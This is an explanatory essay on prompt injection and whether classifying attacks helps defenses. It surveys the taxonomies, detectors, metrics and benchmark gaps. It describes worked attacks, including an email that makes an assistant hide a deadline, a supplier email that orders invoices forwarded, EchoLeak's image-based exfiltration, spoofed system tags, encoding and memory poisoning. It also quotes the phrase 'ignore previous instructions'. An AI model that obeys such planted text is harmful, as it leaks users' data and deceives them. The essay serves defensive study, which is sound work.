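# Do attack taxonomies help or hurt defenses against prompt injection?

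## Prompt injection and the defenses built against it

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows instructions in text that an outsider supplied and that the model should have treated as data. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it. Companies build applications on these models by combining their own instructions with the material to be processed, such as an email or a web page, and the attacker plants commands in that material. Defenders sort these attacks into classes, then train and test their defenses on each class. This may improve defenses generally, or only against the attacks already classified.

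The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which discussed an example Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above it and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied such attacks systematically and already divided them into two classes: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to print the developer's hidden instructions. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a form in which the attacker never interacts with the application directly.

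Practitioners still rank prompt injection as the top security risk for language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that it topped OWASP's August 2026 list for the third year running, though it would have missed the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, says security teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried injection yet. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals who are now developing tools to attack AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. A month earlier, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, had counted four research teams that broke such agents in four different ways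 within ten days. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, cited Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who attributes the problem to the models' architecture.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Fogel's point about architecture is clearer when prompt injection is compared with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. In 2022 Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

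The reason is that a model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, bases his argument on this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. He wrote that every defense inside the model tries to impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain it, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated.

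*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The assistant fetches the inbox, which includes an email that looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant follows the instruction and presents an otherwise ordinary summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect anything.

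Developers try to keep sources of text separate by wrapping each stretch in tags that mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's request or the output of a tool such as the inbox. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep these roles separate internally. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text under different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put text that sounded like a user inside tool tags. In three of the models, the text's style overrode the tags, and the classifiers put the probability that it was user text at roughly 79% to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

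Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a hidden command, and much of the dispute about taxonomies depends on the difference. A model can resist because the command came from a web page, in which case the wording should not matter, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data, in which case it is protected only against roughly similar commands. They argue that current defenses rely mostly on resemblance. If so, how well those defenses work depends heavily on which attacks are chosen for training.

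### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker writes directly to the application. Goodside's translation is one example. Another came days later, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to recite its own instructions and threaten the president.

In indirect injection, the attacker leaves hostile text where the application will later read it, and the victim is usually the user. David C's example is a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview. Greshake and colleagues listed other routes, including web pages that a search assistant retrieves, emails, code repositories, and snippets that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes in without reading.

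A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a drug. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) objected that people kept confusing the two. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead defines a jailbreak as disguising a malicious request as a harmless one, and an injection as disguising user input as a system instruction. The terms are still used loosely. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This can mislead buyers, since a product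 that stops jailbreaks may do little to protect an email assistant from prompt injection.

### Four kinds of defense

The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. Goodside tried this at once, warning GPT-3 that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and telling it not to follow them. GPT-3 printed the taunt anyway. He then put the text into a quoted data format, and another developer, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way around that. Marking off the untrusted text helps somewhat with later models, and David C recommends it to make attacks harder. Developers can also turn a list of attack classes into rules in the prompt, naming the tricks that the model should disregard.

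In adversarial training, the developer plants attacks in training examples and rewards the model for carrying on with the user's task. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes a 2022 attempt that trained GPT-3 models against goal hijacking and prompt leaking, the two classes in Perez and Ribeiro's taxonomy, and stopped most of those attacks. Newer methods generate the attacks automatically. In *LocalAlign* (2026), a generator model receives the user's command and the data, then writes a hostile command of the same general type that calls for a different answer. This similarity makes the two commands harder to tell apart.

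A taxonomy can guide the choice of training data for this kind of defense, and some evidence suggests that the choice matters more than the quantity. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that researchers retrained the same small model on the output of two automated attack tools. In later tests, the most effective attacker against each version succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the one trained on 7,132 successful attacks, and in only 11 against the one trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger set contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool a bonus for using a technique it has not used before. Forty tasks is a small test, but the larger set also produced worse results in three of the four setups they tried.

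A detector is a separate model or rule that labels an input as an attack or as harmless, ideally before the main model acts on it. The simplest detectors block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this approach because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Other detectors are trained on labeled examples, which developers can choose using a list of attack classes. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes one such trained detector, includes a table with entries ranging from encodings such as Base64 to servile language and delayed attacks.

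Detecting injections is difficult because harmless material is full of instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) distinguishes instructions that conflict with the application's task from those that agree with it. For example, if a coding assistant has been told to avoid endless loops, a request to make sure there are none is harmless, but a remark that the code is allowed to include them is not. A detector that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to injection. Willison's 2022 post included an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text ended by asking the injection detector to report nothing.

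System-level defenses assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what an AI system can do after reading untrusted text, whatever the text says. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, commends Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Under this rule, an unsupervised assistant that reads strangers' emails and sees private files could not send anything. Such limits do not require a list of attack wordings, but a list of delivery routes and attackers' goals may still help designers decide what to restrict and help testers check the restrictions. Fogel classes such rules as ways to contain damage and says that some attacks work with only two of the properties present.

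### How defenders measure success

Suppose a test sends an email assistant 100 hostile messages and 1,000 harmless ones. A detector flags 90 of the hostile messages, so its detection rate is 90%. It also flags 20 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. The other ten hostile messages get through, and the assistant obeys four of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 4%.

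When attacks are rare, as in a real inbox, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent means that most alarms are false. Among 10,000 messages of which 10 are attacks, the same detector would raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones. Its owner will probably want a stricter threshold, which will catch fewer attacks.

Most detectors give each input a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless messages score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing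 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in practice, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss many attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

Success rates depend just as much on the denominator. In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran on 13 leading models, since superseded, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. Participants asked for a formal verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, and dividing by that number instead would give a rate of 12.8%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Even at 0.5%, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success if attempts were independent, which they are not quite.

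Test results also depend on who writes the attacks and when. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written before the defense was known. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defense, as the competitors could do after watching each agent's reply. Defenses can do much worse against adaptive attacks. Willison reports that adaptive attackers got past most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, though the claimed attack success rates for the majority were near zero. Changing an attack to evade detection sometimes makes it less able to steer the model. *AlignSentinel* tested attacks optimized to evade its detector on one model. The share the detector missed rose from 0% to 5%, but the share that could steer the model, ignoring the detector, fell from 48% to 20%.

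### Four uses of a taxonomy

A taxonomy can give engineers a shared vocabulary, so that one who finds a hostile email can describe it in terms that others will recognize. Greshake and colleagues organized their taxonomy by threat, such as fraud or theft of information, rather than by technique, because they expected techniques to change.

A taxonomy can serve as a training plan, as in PIPETTE, where the classes determine which attacks the model learns from. It can also serve as a test plan, which requires testers to try something from every class instead of many variants of their favorite attack. Finally, it can support a claim of completeness. A vendor reports that a product handles every class on some published list, and the buyer takes the product to be safe. Such a claim relies on coverage, the share of a taxonomy's classes that a defense or test suite addresses. Full coverage of a ten-class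 taxonomy does not imply protection against an eleventh class.

A single verdict on taxonomies would be of little use, because the same list may help in the first of these roles and do harm in the last. For training and testing, the question is whether a defense built with a taxonomy has a lower attack success rate than one built without it, given the same effort and the same false positive rate. The attacks in this comparison must come from outside the list or from an attacker who has studied the defense. For claims of completeness, the question is whether high coverage predicts a low attack success rate under those same conditions.

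## What an attack class is and how taxonomies draw the lines

Coverage is a share of attack classes, so a coverage figure means little to a reader who doesn't know what the classes are. An attack class groups attacks that share a property, and a taxonomy is a set of classes with rules for placing attacks in them. Some taxonomies sort prompt injections by how the attacker worded the text. Others sort them by how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted, how the attacker found the wording, or which weakness in the model made the attack work. Each of these five properties is an axis, and every attack has a place on all of them.

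For example, a company's assistant summarizes incoming email and can also send messages. An employee asks only for a summary of an email that came from a supplier's address under the heading "Payment policy notice". According to the email, a new policy requires the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address before summarizing the message.

### One email on five axes

Classified by technique, the email fits four labels. It contains a command, presents that command as a step to complete before the user's own task, and backs it with a claim of authority. An analyst could also call the policy a pretext, meaning an innocent-sounding purpose for a hostile request. All four labels are correct, and nothing in the text makes any of them the main one.

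The delivery is indirect prompt injection through a single plain-text email. The same words could arrive in a web page, a PDF or the description of a software tool. Hiding them from the employee in white type would also be a change in delivery, because the model would still receive ordinary text.

The goal is to steal data. If the attacker kept the policy language but asked the assistant to approve a false invoice, the technique and delivery would stay the same, but the goal would become fraud.

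The search method is how the attacker found the wording. A person probably wrote this email by hand, but a program could have produced the same text by generating thousands of versions and keeping the one that worked. The text alone may not reveal which method the attacker used. The method still matters to defenders because a program that found one working version can usually find more.

The fifth axis, weakness, is the most speculative. The assistant may have obeyed because it separates instructions from data poorly, or because its training made it responsive to people in authority. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the policy language and see whether the success rate fell.

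EchoLeak, a real attack that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, shows why defenders need more than one axis. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) breaks it down along these lines. An email led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because its text addressed the human reader and never mentioned AI. The text presented the request as routine steps and asked, "for compliance", that the email not be mentioned. The reply leaked the data by loading an image from an approved address. A better detector would address the wording, stricter rules on what Copilot retrieves would address the delivery, and blocking the image would address the theft, but a label on one axis points to only one of these repairs.

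### When one list mixes axes

Suppose a security team sorts attacks into four classes: fake authority, email injection, data theft and optimized gibberish (a meaningless string that a program found by trial and error). Each label makes sense alone, but the supplier's email belongs to the first three. If analysts must choose one class, they will choose different ones, and an apparent rise in email injection from one year to the next may only reflect a change of analyst.

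Testing suffers more, because a tester who needs an attack from every class can use the supplier's email for three classes and one gibberish string for the fourth, then report full coverage after two attacks. A scheme with only six techniques, four delivery routes and five goals has 120 combinations, and a single list of those 15 labels makes it hard to see how few of the combinations anyone has tried.

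Mixed lists also spoil held-out-class tests, in which researchers keep one class out of a detector's training data to test whether the detector can still catch it. If they hold out fake authority but leave the supplier's email in the training data under data theft, the detector has already been trained on an example of fake authority, and its score will be too high.

Published schemes have this fault. A 2024 scheme by Rossi and colleagues, as described by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts direct injections mainly by technique and indirect ones mainly by delivery. It would label how the supplier's email arrived but not the technique it uses. Another scheme, by Wang and colleagues, sorts attacks mainly by how attackers generate the text, so most handwritten attacks fall under "manual template".

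### How the main schemes compare

The best-known list is the OWASP Top 10 (2026). Hundreds of experts contributed to it, drawing on thousands of incidents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST, sets out a broader scheme that covers attacks on all kinds of machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that groups attack methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at each stage of an operation.

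Other schemes concentrate on prompts. Open-Prompt-Injection, a 2024 benchmark, has five attack types. The security company CrowdStrike names more than 220 techniques in its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 papers, focusing mostly on jailbreaks, and built separate taxonomies of attacks, defenses and model weaknesses. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey common in computer security.) Damianakis and Psounis released their scheme, PIAtlas, in October 2026.

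| Scheme | What it sorts by | Size | How its makers built it | Where the supplier's email goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Risk to the application | 10 risks | Expert ranking informed by incidents | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Nested categories | Literature review and expert consultation | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise |
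| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic, then method | Dozens of methods | Catalogue with case studies | Indirect prompt injection, then data theft through an agent's tool |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | How the attacker joins a command to the data | 5 types | Derived from a formal definition | Naive attack |
| CrowdStrike | Delivery path and prompting method | 220+ techniques | Catalogue of named techniques | Indirect path plus one or more prompting methods |
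| Hong and colleagues | Attacker's access, then mechanism | 3 linked taxonomies | Manual coding of papers, after a first sort with GPT-4.1 | Outside its main subject; nearest label is intent concealment |
| PIAtlas | Technique only | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 131 sub-techniques | Derived from a model of how an AI handles instructions | Instruction manipulation, social engineering |

The ten OWASP risks mix attacks with outcomes and design faults. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data poisoning, which is an attack, alongside misinformation, an outcome, and excessive agency, a design fault. The entries also overlap. The supplier's email is a prompt injection that causes a disclosure because someone gave the assistant more power than it needed. This overlap does little harm to a manager deciding what to fix first. Coker notes that excessive agency rose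 from sixth place to third in the new edition, which is useful to know when setting a budget. But treating the ten entries as a checklist of attacks would be a mistake.

The NIST scheme keeps its axes more distinct. According to an OECD summary, they are what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy), what access and abilities the attacker has, and how much the attacker knows about how the system learns. Vassilev and colleagues also pair each category with countermeasures and assess their limits. ATLAS preserves the order of events, which helps an investigator write up an incident. Neither scheme helps much in choosing training examples for a detector. Damianakis and Psounis found that only three of the ATLAS methods they examined describe how an attacker builds the text, apart from a list of strategies under jailbreaking.

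### How PIAtlas derives its six classes

A taxonomist can collect examples and group the ones that look alike, or start from a principle and work out what classes must exist. CrowdStrike's catalogue and the HackAPrompt competition's list of 29 techniques were built the first way. Damianakis and Psounis started from a principle, although known attacks guided them. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker can change to get the model to comply.

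They base their answer on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. In this account, the model makes six decisions: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognizes an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form for its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text and defines one class of attack. They are describing the model's behavior and do not suggest that it contains six corresponding components.

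The supplier's request can take all six forms:

| Class | What the attacker changes | The request to forward invoices | A defense aimed at this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A step to complete before the summary | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The command inside a fake system tag | Marking off untrusted text |
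| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read it | The command in Base64 or another language | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that payment policy requires it | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A statement that the assistant is now in "audit mode" | Training the model to behave the same in any scenario |
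| Output coercion | The form of the response | An order to begin with "Invoices sent" and ask no questions | Checking the model's output |

The taxonomy relies heavily on rules for telling similar classes apart. A claim of authority is social engineering when written in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing when made with a fake system tag. Posing as an accountant is social engineering, while telling the assistant to act as one is scenario framing. A real-world deadline counts as social engineering, and the word "important" counts as instruction manipulation. Text hidden only from humans, such as a comment in a web page's code, belongs to delivery, but invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation. Annotators decode any hidden text first because they must read it to apply the other rules.

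PIAtlas doesn't classify attacks by delivery, goal or search method. It counts a gibberish string found by an optimizer as obfuscation because of what the string looks like. This avoids the mixed-axis problem but omits things that matter in practice. When Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, they found that much of the ingenuity had gone into delivery. In one, the attacker took over Perplexity's Comet browser with a plain instruction behind a Reddit spoiler tag. PIAtlas would classify that attack only as instruction manipulation.

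### Testing the schemes

A good taxonomy should be exclusive and exhaustive, so that each attack belongs to exactly one class. It should be repeatable, so that two people working separately classify an attack the same way. It should also be useful, in that knowing an attack's class changes what somebody does.

Hardly any scheme limits each whole attack to one class, and it is doubtful that one should. Hong and colleagues give a method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. They contrast this with a 2026 survey that files each jailbreak under its dominant mechanism. Classifying the supplier's email that way would mean deciding whether the authority claim or the added step contributes more to the attack's success, and the answer could differ between models.

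PIAtlas assigns classes to stretches of text rather than to whole attacks. Each stretch gets one class, except that obfuscation can overlap with another class because it rewrites that class's words. A whole attack can therefore have several classes. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates (reusable texts with the attacker's request left blank) from 13 benchmarks, and the median template had two classes and three techniques. They also labeled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, and only 4% had a single class.

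These combinations complicate held-out-class tests. To hold out social engineering, researchers must remove every attack that uses it, including attacks they think of mainly as spoofing. They cannot hold out instruction manipulation, because it appears in 99% of the benchmark templates and removing those would leave almost no training data.

#### Does anything fall outside the six classes?

To test whether the six classes in PIAtlas are exhaustive, Damianakis and Psounis compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets. They found no category that required a seventh class. They placed 779 in at least one of the six and found that the other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a delivery route.

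This is good evidence that PIAtlas can accommodate what people have already described, but weaker evidence that six classes are enough, because the rules make a misfit unlikely. Every injection gives an instruction, so it qualifies as instruction manipulation and goes in that class by default if it fits nowhere else. A misfit would have required a category describing a way of changing the text that the six parts could not explain. The authors made these judgments themselves, and a few were loose. For example, one strategy in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's prompts, was to mention an access code without knowing its value, and the authors filed it under the closest match.

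The comparison also cannot reveal a kind of attack that nobody has published. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this and call the six classes a heuristic approximation. They would add a class for a mechanism that no existing class covers, but only if it had appeared in at least three independent public sources and needed its own kind of defense. This is a sensible way to keep a reference work stable, but the first victims of a new mechanism would face it before it had a class. The scheme also excludes some attacks by design, including images subtly altered to steer a model without any readable instruction.

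The older schemes do worse in this comparison. Only 8 of the 29 schemes described in detail have a category for structural spoofing. ATLAS names it, but NIST and OWASP do not, even though it appears in about 76% of the LLMail-Inject templates. A vendor could address every OWASP or NIST category without testing a fake system tag. Open-Prompt-Injection does include spoofing, as a fake completed answer, but its five types cover only two PIAtlas classes. It too was derived from a principle, so deriving a scheme from a principle does not guarantee that it is exhaustive.

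#### Do different people assign the same labels?

Damianakis and Psounis used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label all 8,663 templates. The model had to quote the words that justified each label, and more than 99.5% of the quotations appeared word for word in the text. The first author then labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers or the source of each template.

The model and the author agreed closely on classes and less closely on techniques. Their micro-F1, a score that penalizes both extra and missing labels and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 counts partial matches, and the gap is wider for exact ones. The two chose exactly the same set of classes for 87% of the templates, but exactly the same set of techniques for only 56%. Part of the gap arises because 34 possible techniques offer more chances to disagree than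 six classes. Still, anyone who trains or tests a defense on individual techniques will be working with noisy labels.

Few of the disagreements involved the boundaries that look most troublesome. Only two templates switched class across any of the four pairs picked out in advance, which included authority in prose versus authority in a fake tag. The model tended to over-apply some labels. For example, it applied the obfuscation label to 110 of the 300 templates, while the author applied it to 100.

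The experiment had only one human annotator, who had helped write the rules, so it cannot show whether two people would agree. A more convincing test would measure agreement between two outsiders who had only the written rules, and I would expect that agreement to be lower.

#### Does knowing the class change a decision?

The OWASP ranking helps a manager set priorities, and ATLAS helps an investigator record an incident. PIAtlas is most useful to people who design tests, because it can show what a test suite leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis found that four benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, each use only two to four of the six classes, and none includes scenario framing. A system can therefore score well on any one of these benchmarks while at least two classes go untested. Damianakis and Psounis have also begun using the classes to guide automated attacks.

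The labels also show that benchmark attacks differ from those of determined attackers. Obfuscation appears in 5% of the benchmark templates but about 69% of those from LLMail-Inject, where competitors could adjust to the defenses. Correcting for the model's labeling errors lowers the second figure to 63%, which is still a large gap. However, LLMail-Inject is a single competition, and the figures count how often people tried obfuscation, not how often it worked.

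Success rates for whole classes need more caution. Hong and colleagues tested 20 jailbreak attacks on 11 models and found that leaving out a single method could reverse which of two categories had the higher success rate. They also found that some attacks failed because the model could not carry out the disguised request, rather than because it refused. A class of encoded attacks might therefore fail on a weak model but succeed on a better one that can decode them.

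### Why broad classes say less about detection

Making a taxonomy exhaustive is easy if its classes are broad. A single class, "text that a model wrongly obeys", would include every prompt injection but wouldn't help defenders. Dividing attacks into encoded and unencoded text also leaves no gaps, and defenders can learn from it to decode text before checking it. But the unencoded class still groups the supplier's email with thousands of attacks that look nothing like it.

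Narrow classes have the opposite problem. If a class consists of emails that cite a payment policy and ask for invoices, a detector can learn the words they share, but an attacker can leave the class by citing a tax audit instead. A catalogue of 220 such techniques gives testers concrete things to try, but its length does not show how many techniques are missing.

PIAtlas places narrow techniques inside broad classes to try to get the benefits of both. A new excuse for requesting invoices would still be social engineering, even if no sub-technique described it. But a detector trained on the old excuses might miss it, because it may share very little wording with them even though it persuades the model in the same way.

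Damianakis and Psounis found some evidence that the PIAtlas labels correspond to something in the text. They ran the 4,663 benchmark templates through a text encoder, a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. They instructed the encoder to represent each text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic, then used an algorithm to group the results without using the labels. The groups matched the PIAtlas labels better than sorting by benchmark did, scoring 0.51 against 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

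The correspondence mostly disappeared across benchmarks. In the authors' ten-group map, two templates with identical techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. The rate for pairs chosen at random was 15%. Each benchmark's writing style affected the grouping more than the technique did. A detector trained to recognize attacks might do better than a general-purpose encoder, but a shared name in the taxonomy doesn't guarantee that it will recognize a technique written in a new style.

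## How sorting attacks into classes can help defenders

A taxonomy can be useful even if detectors fail to recognize a technique in every style of writing. The case for sorting attacks rests on four premises:

1. Successful attacks fall into a limited number of groups.
2. The attacks in a group share something that a defender can detect or block.
3. Labeling attacks by group shows which groups a defender's training data and tests leave out.
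4. Filling those gaps protects a system better than spending the same effort on unsorted attacks.

If all four are true, sorting attacks into classes improves defense. The fourth is easy to overlook, but without it the other three show only that a taxonomy is informative.

### Do attacks cluster?

Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so no one can test them all. They conjecture that successful attacks form dense regions, one for each technique, with gaps between them that small edits rarely cross. If they are right, a defender could test one region at a time. To confirm the conjecture, someone would have to show that successful attacks from unrelated sources lie close together when they use the same technique.

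Their map of benchmark templates provides only modest support. Of its 4,663 templates, 2,000 came from one benchmark, ASB, which inserted the same 400 tool names into a handful of standard wrappers. An algorithm can easily tell those wrappers apart. Without ASB, the groups' match with the PIAtlas labels fell from 0.51 to 0.37, compared with 0.32 for sorting by benchmark. The map also includes templates whether or not they ever worked.

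Automated attackers provide better evidence because researchers can study their successful attacks separately. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, labeled the successful attacks of three such tools against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The most successful tool, Climbing the Hill, had been trained earlier by trial and error, and over 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. A second tool, PIMiner, draws on a library of strategies collected beforehand. Its three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successful attacks.

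So any one attacker's successes do cluster, but where they cluster seems to depend on the attacker. Against the same model, about 74% of PIMiner's successes used obfuscation, nearly always by rewriting the command as code or data, compared with under 4% of the successes of Damianakis and Psounis's own tool. The main objection to the first premise is that the clusters may reflect the habits of whoever wrote the attacks, and an attacker with different habits may succeed somewhere else. Damianakis and Psounis treat the regions as an intuition that guided their design and do not claim to have proved that the regions exist.

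### What the attacks in a class share

*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025), from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, argues that the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS categories are useful at a high level but too coarse to show what attacks have in common or to guide defenses that inspect prompts. An engineer who reads that "prompt injection" is the top risk still doesn't know what to look for. HiddenLayer's taxonomy names more specific techniques, such as "refusal suppression", in which the attacker forbids the model to use words that express refusal. If a model proves vulnerable to this technique, the engineer can tune a filter or adjust training for the whole category instead of blocking prompts one at a time.

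This is a vendor's case for its own taxonomy, and the announcement includes no measurements. Parker and colleagues also concede that harmless prompts can fall into their categories, which would cause false positives. They acknowledge that malicious prompts may use no special technique, and those attacks would fall outside every category.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) develops prompt-shield, a free tool that combines many detectors, and tests it with only its fixed text patterns switched on. These patterns caught 63% of 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, but the rate varied widely by class. On average, they caught about 92% of explicit overrides, 99% of attempts to extract data and 37% of subtle indirect injections.

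A pattern matcher can look for the phrases that overrides reuse, such as "ignore previous instructions", and for the web addresses or account details in attempts to extract data. Subtle injections look like ordinary requests. The second premise therefore holds for only the first two classes, at least with this type of detector.

This result follows partly from how the classes are defined, however. Munirathinam grouped the benchmarks' results by class to bring out a common pattern, and the "subtle" class consists of attacks without override keywords, so a detector that searches for keywords will naturally do badly on it. Even so, the breakdown would help a buyer. The same patterns caught 85% of attacks in one benchmark, InjecAgent, and 55% in another, Garak, mostly because the benchmarks contain different mixtures of attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 85%, although the patterns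 caught only 39% of the InjecAgent subset without override wording.

The figure for a class can also depend heavily on how the attacks are worded. Munirathinam later put 30 paraphrased attacks, six from each of five families, into generated business documents. Even with two additional detectors, prompt-shield caught only three of the six overrides and one of the six attempts to extract the system prompt, though it caught all 18 of the other attacks. Six attacks per family is a very small sample, but catching half the overrides is far below 92%.

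#### When the text alone is not enough

A deeper objection is that the attack text may not contain the feature a defender needs. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but is following a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, so a label based on the sentence alone cannot separate the two cases.

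Chang and colleagues still sort attacks into classes. They classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that receives it, along nine dimensions with two categories each. They build the second premise into the taxonomy by including a dimension only if moving an attack from one category to the other changes what a defense must observe, where it must intervene or what it must assume.

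One of their dimensions is whether the attack tries to modify the agent, for example by planting a false rule in its long-term memory. A defense that restricts what untrusted documents can do may block an immediate attack but still let the agent store the rule. When the agent retrieves the rule in a later session, it may trust it. A defender who knows an attack is of this kind knows to control what the agent writes to memory, which they could not learn from a list of wordings.

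Defenders can also sort attacks by whether they depend on a condition. Some defenses test for injections by running the agent on a substitute task and checking whether it misbehaves. An instruction that takes effect only when the user asks to pay an invoice may do nothing during such a test.

### What labels reveal about tests

The third premise has the most direct support. The PIAtlas labels showed that common agent benchmarks were missing whole classes of attacks. Chang and colleagues found similar gaps using a very different scheme, which has nine two-way dimensions. These produce 144 pairs of categories, such as a hidden instruction that also modifies the agent, and 13% of the pairs, or about 19, appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they examined.

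They then used the taxonomy to fill some of the gaps. They took 40 cases from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and had a program rewrite each one to fit a requested combination of categories. The new versions revealed successful attacks that the original 40 had missed, so at least some of the gaps contained real weaknesses. But any 40 new attacks might have done the same, so the experiment cannot show that using the labels found weaknesses faster than unguided rewriting would have.

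Skipping a class of attacks in testing can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a system's score for each class is the share of scenarios in which it survives the best attacker restricted to that class. An attacker can choose any class, so the system is only as strong as its lowest score. A tester who tries only some of the classes can overstate that lowest score but never understate it. For example, if a system survives 95%, 90% and 40% of scenarios in three classes and the tester skips the third, the tester will report 90% instead of 40%.

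The *AutoPI* paper cites a real case of this kind from Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios against an attacker that was free to adapt and had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker was limited to one technique, inserting fake conversational turns, the model survived only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but apparently never exploited it fully.

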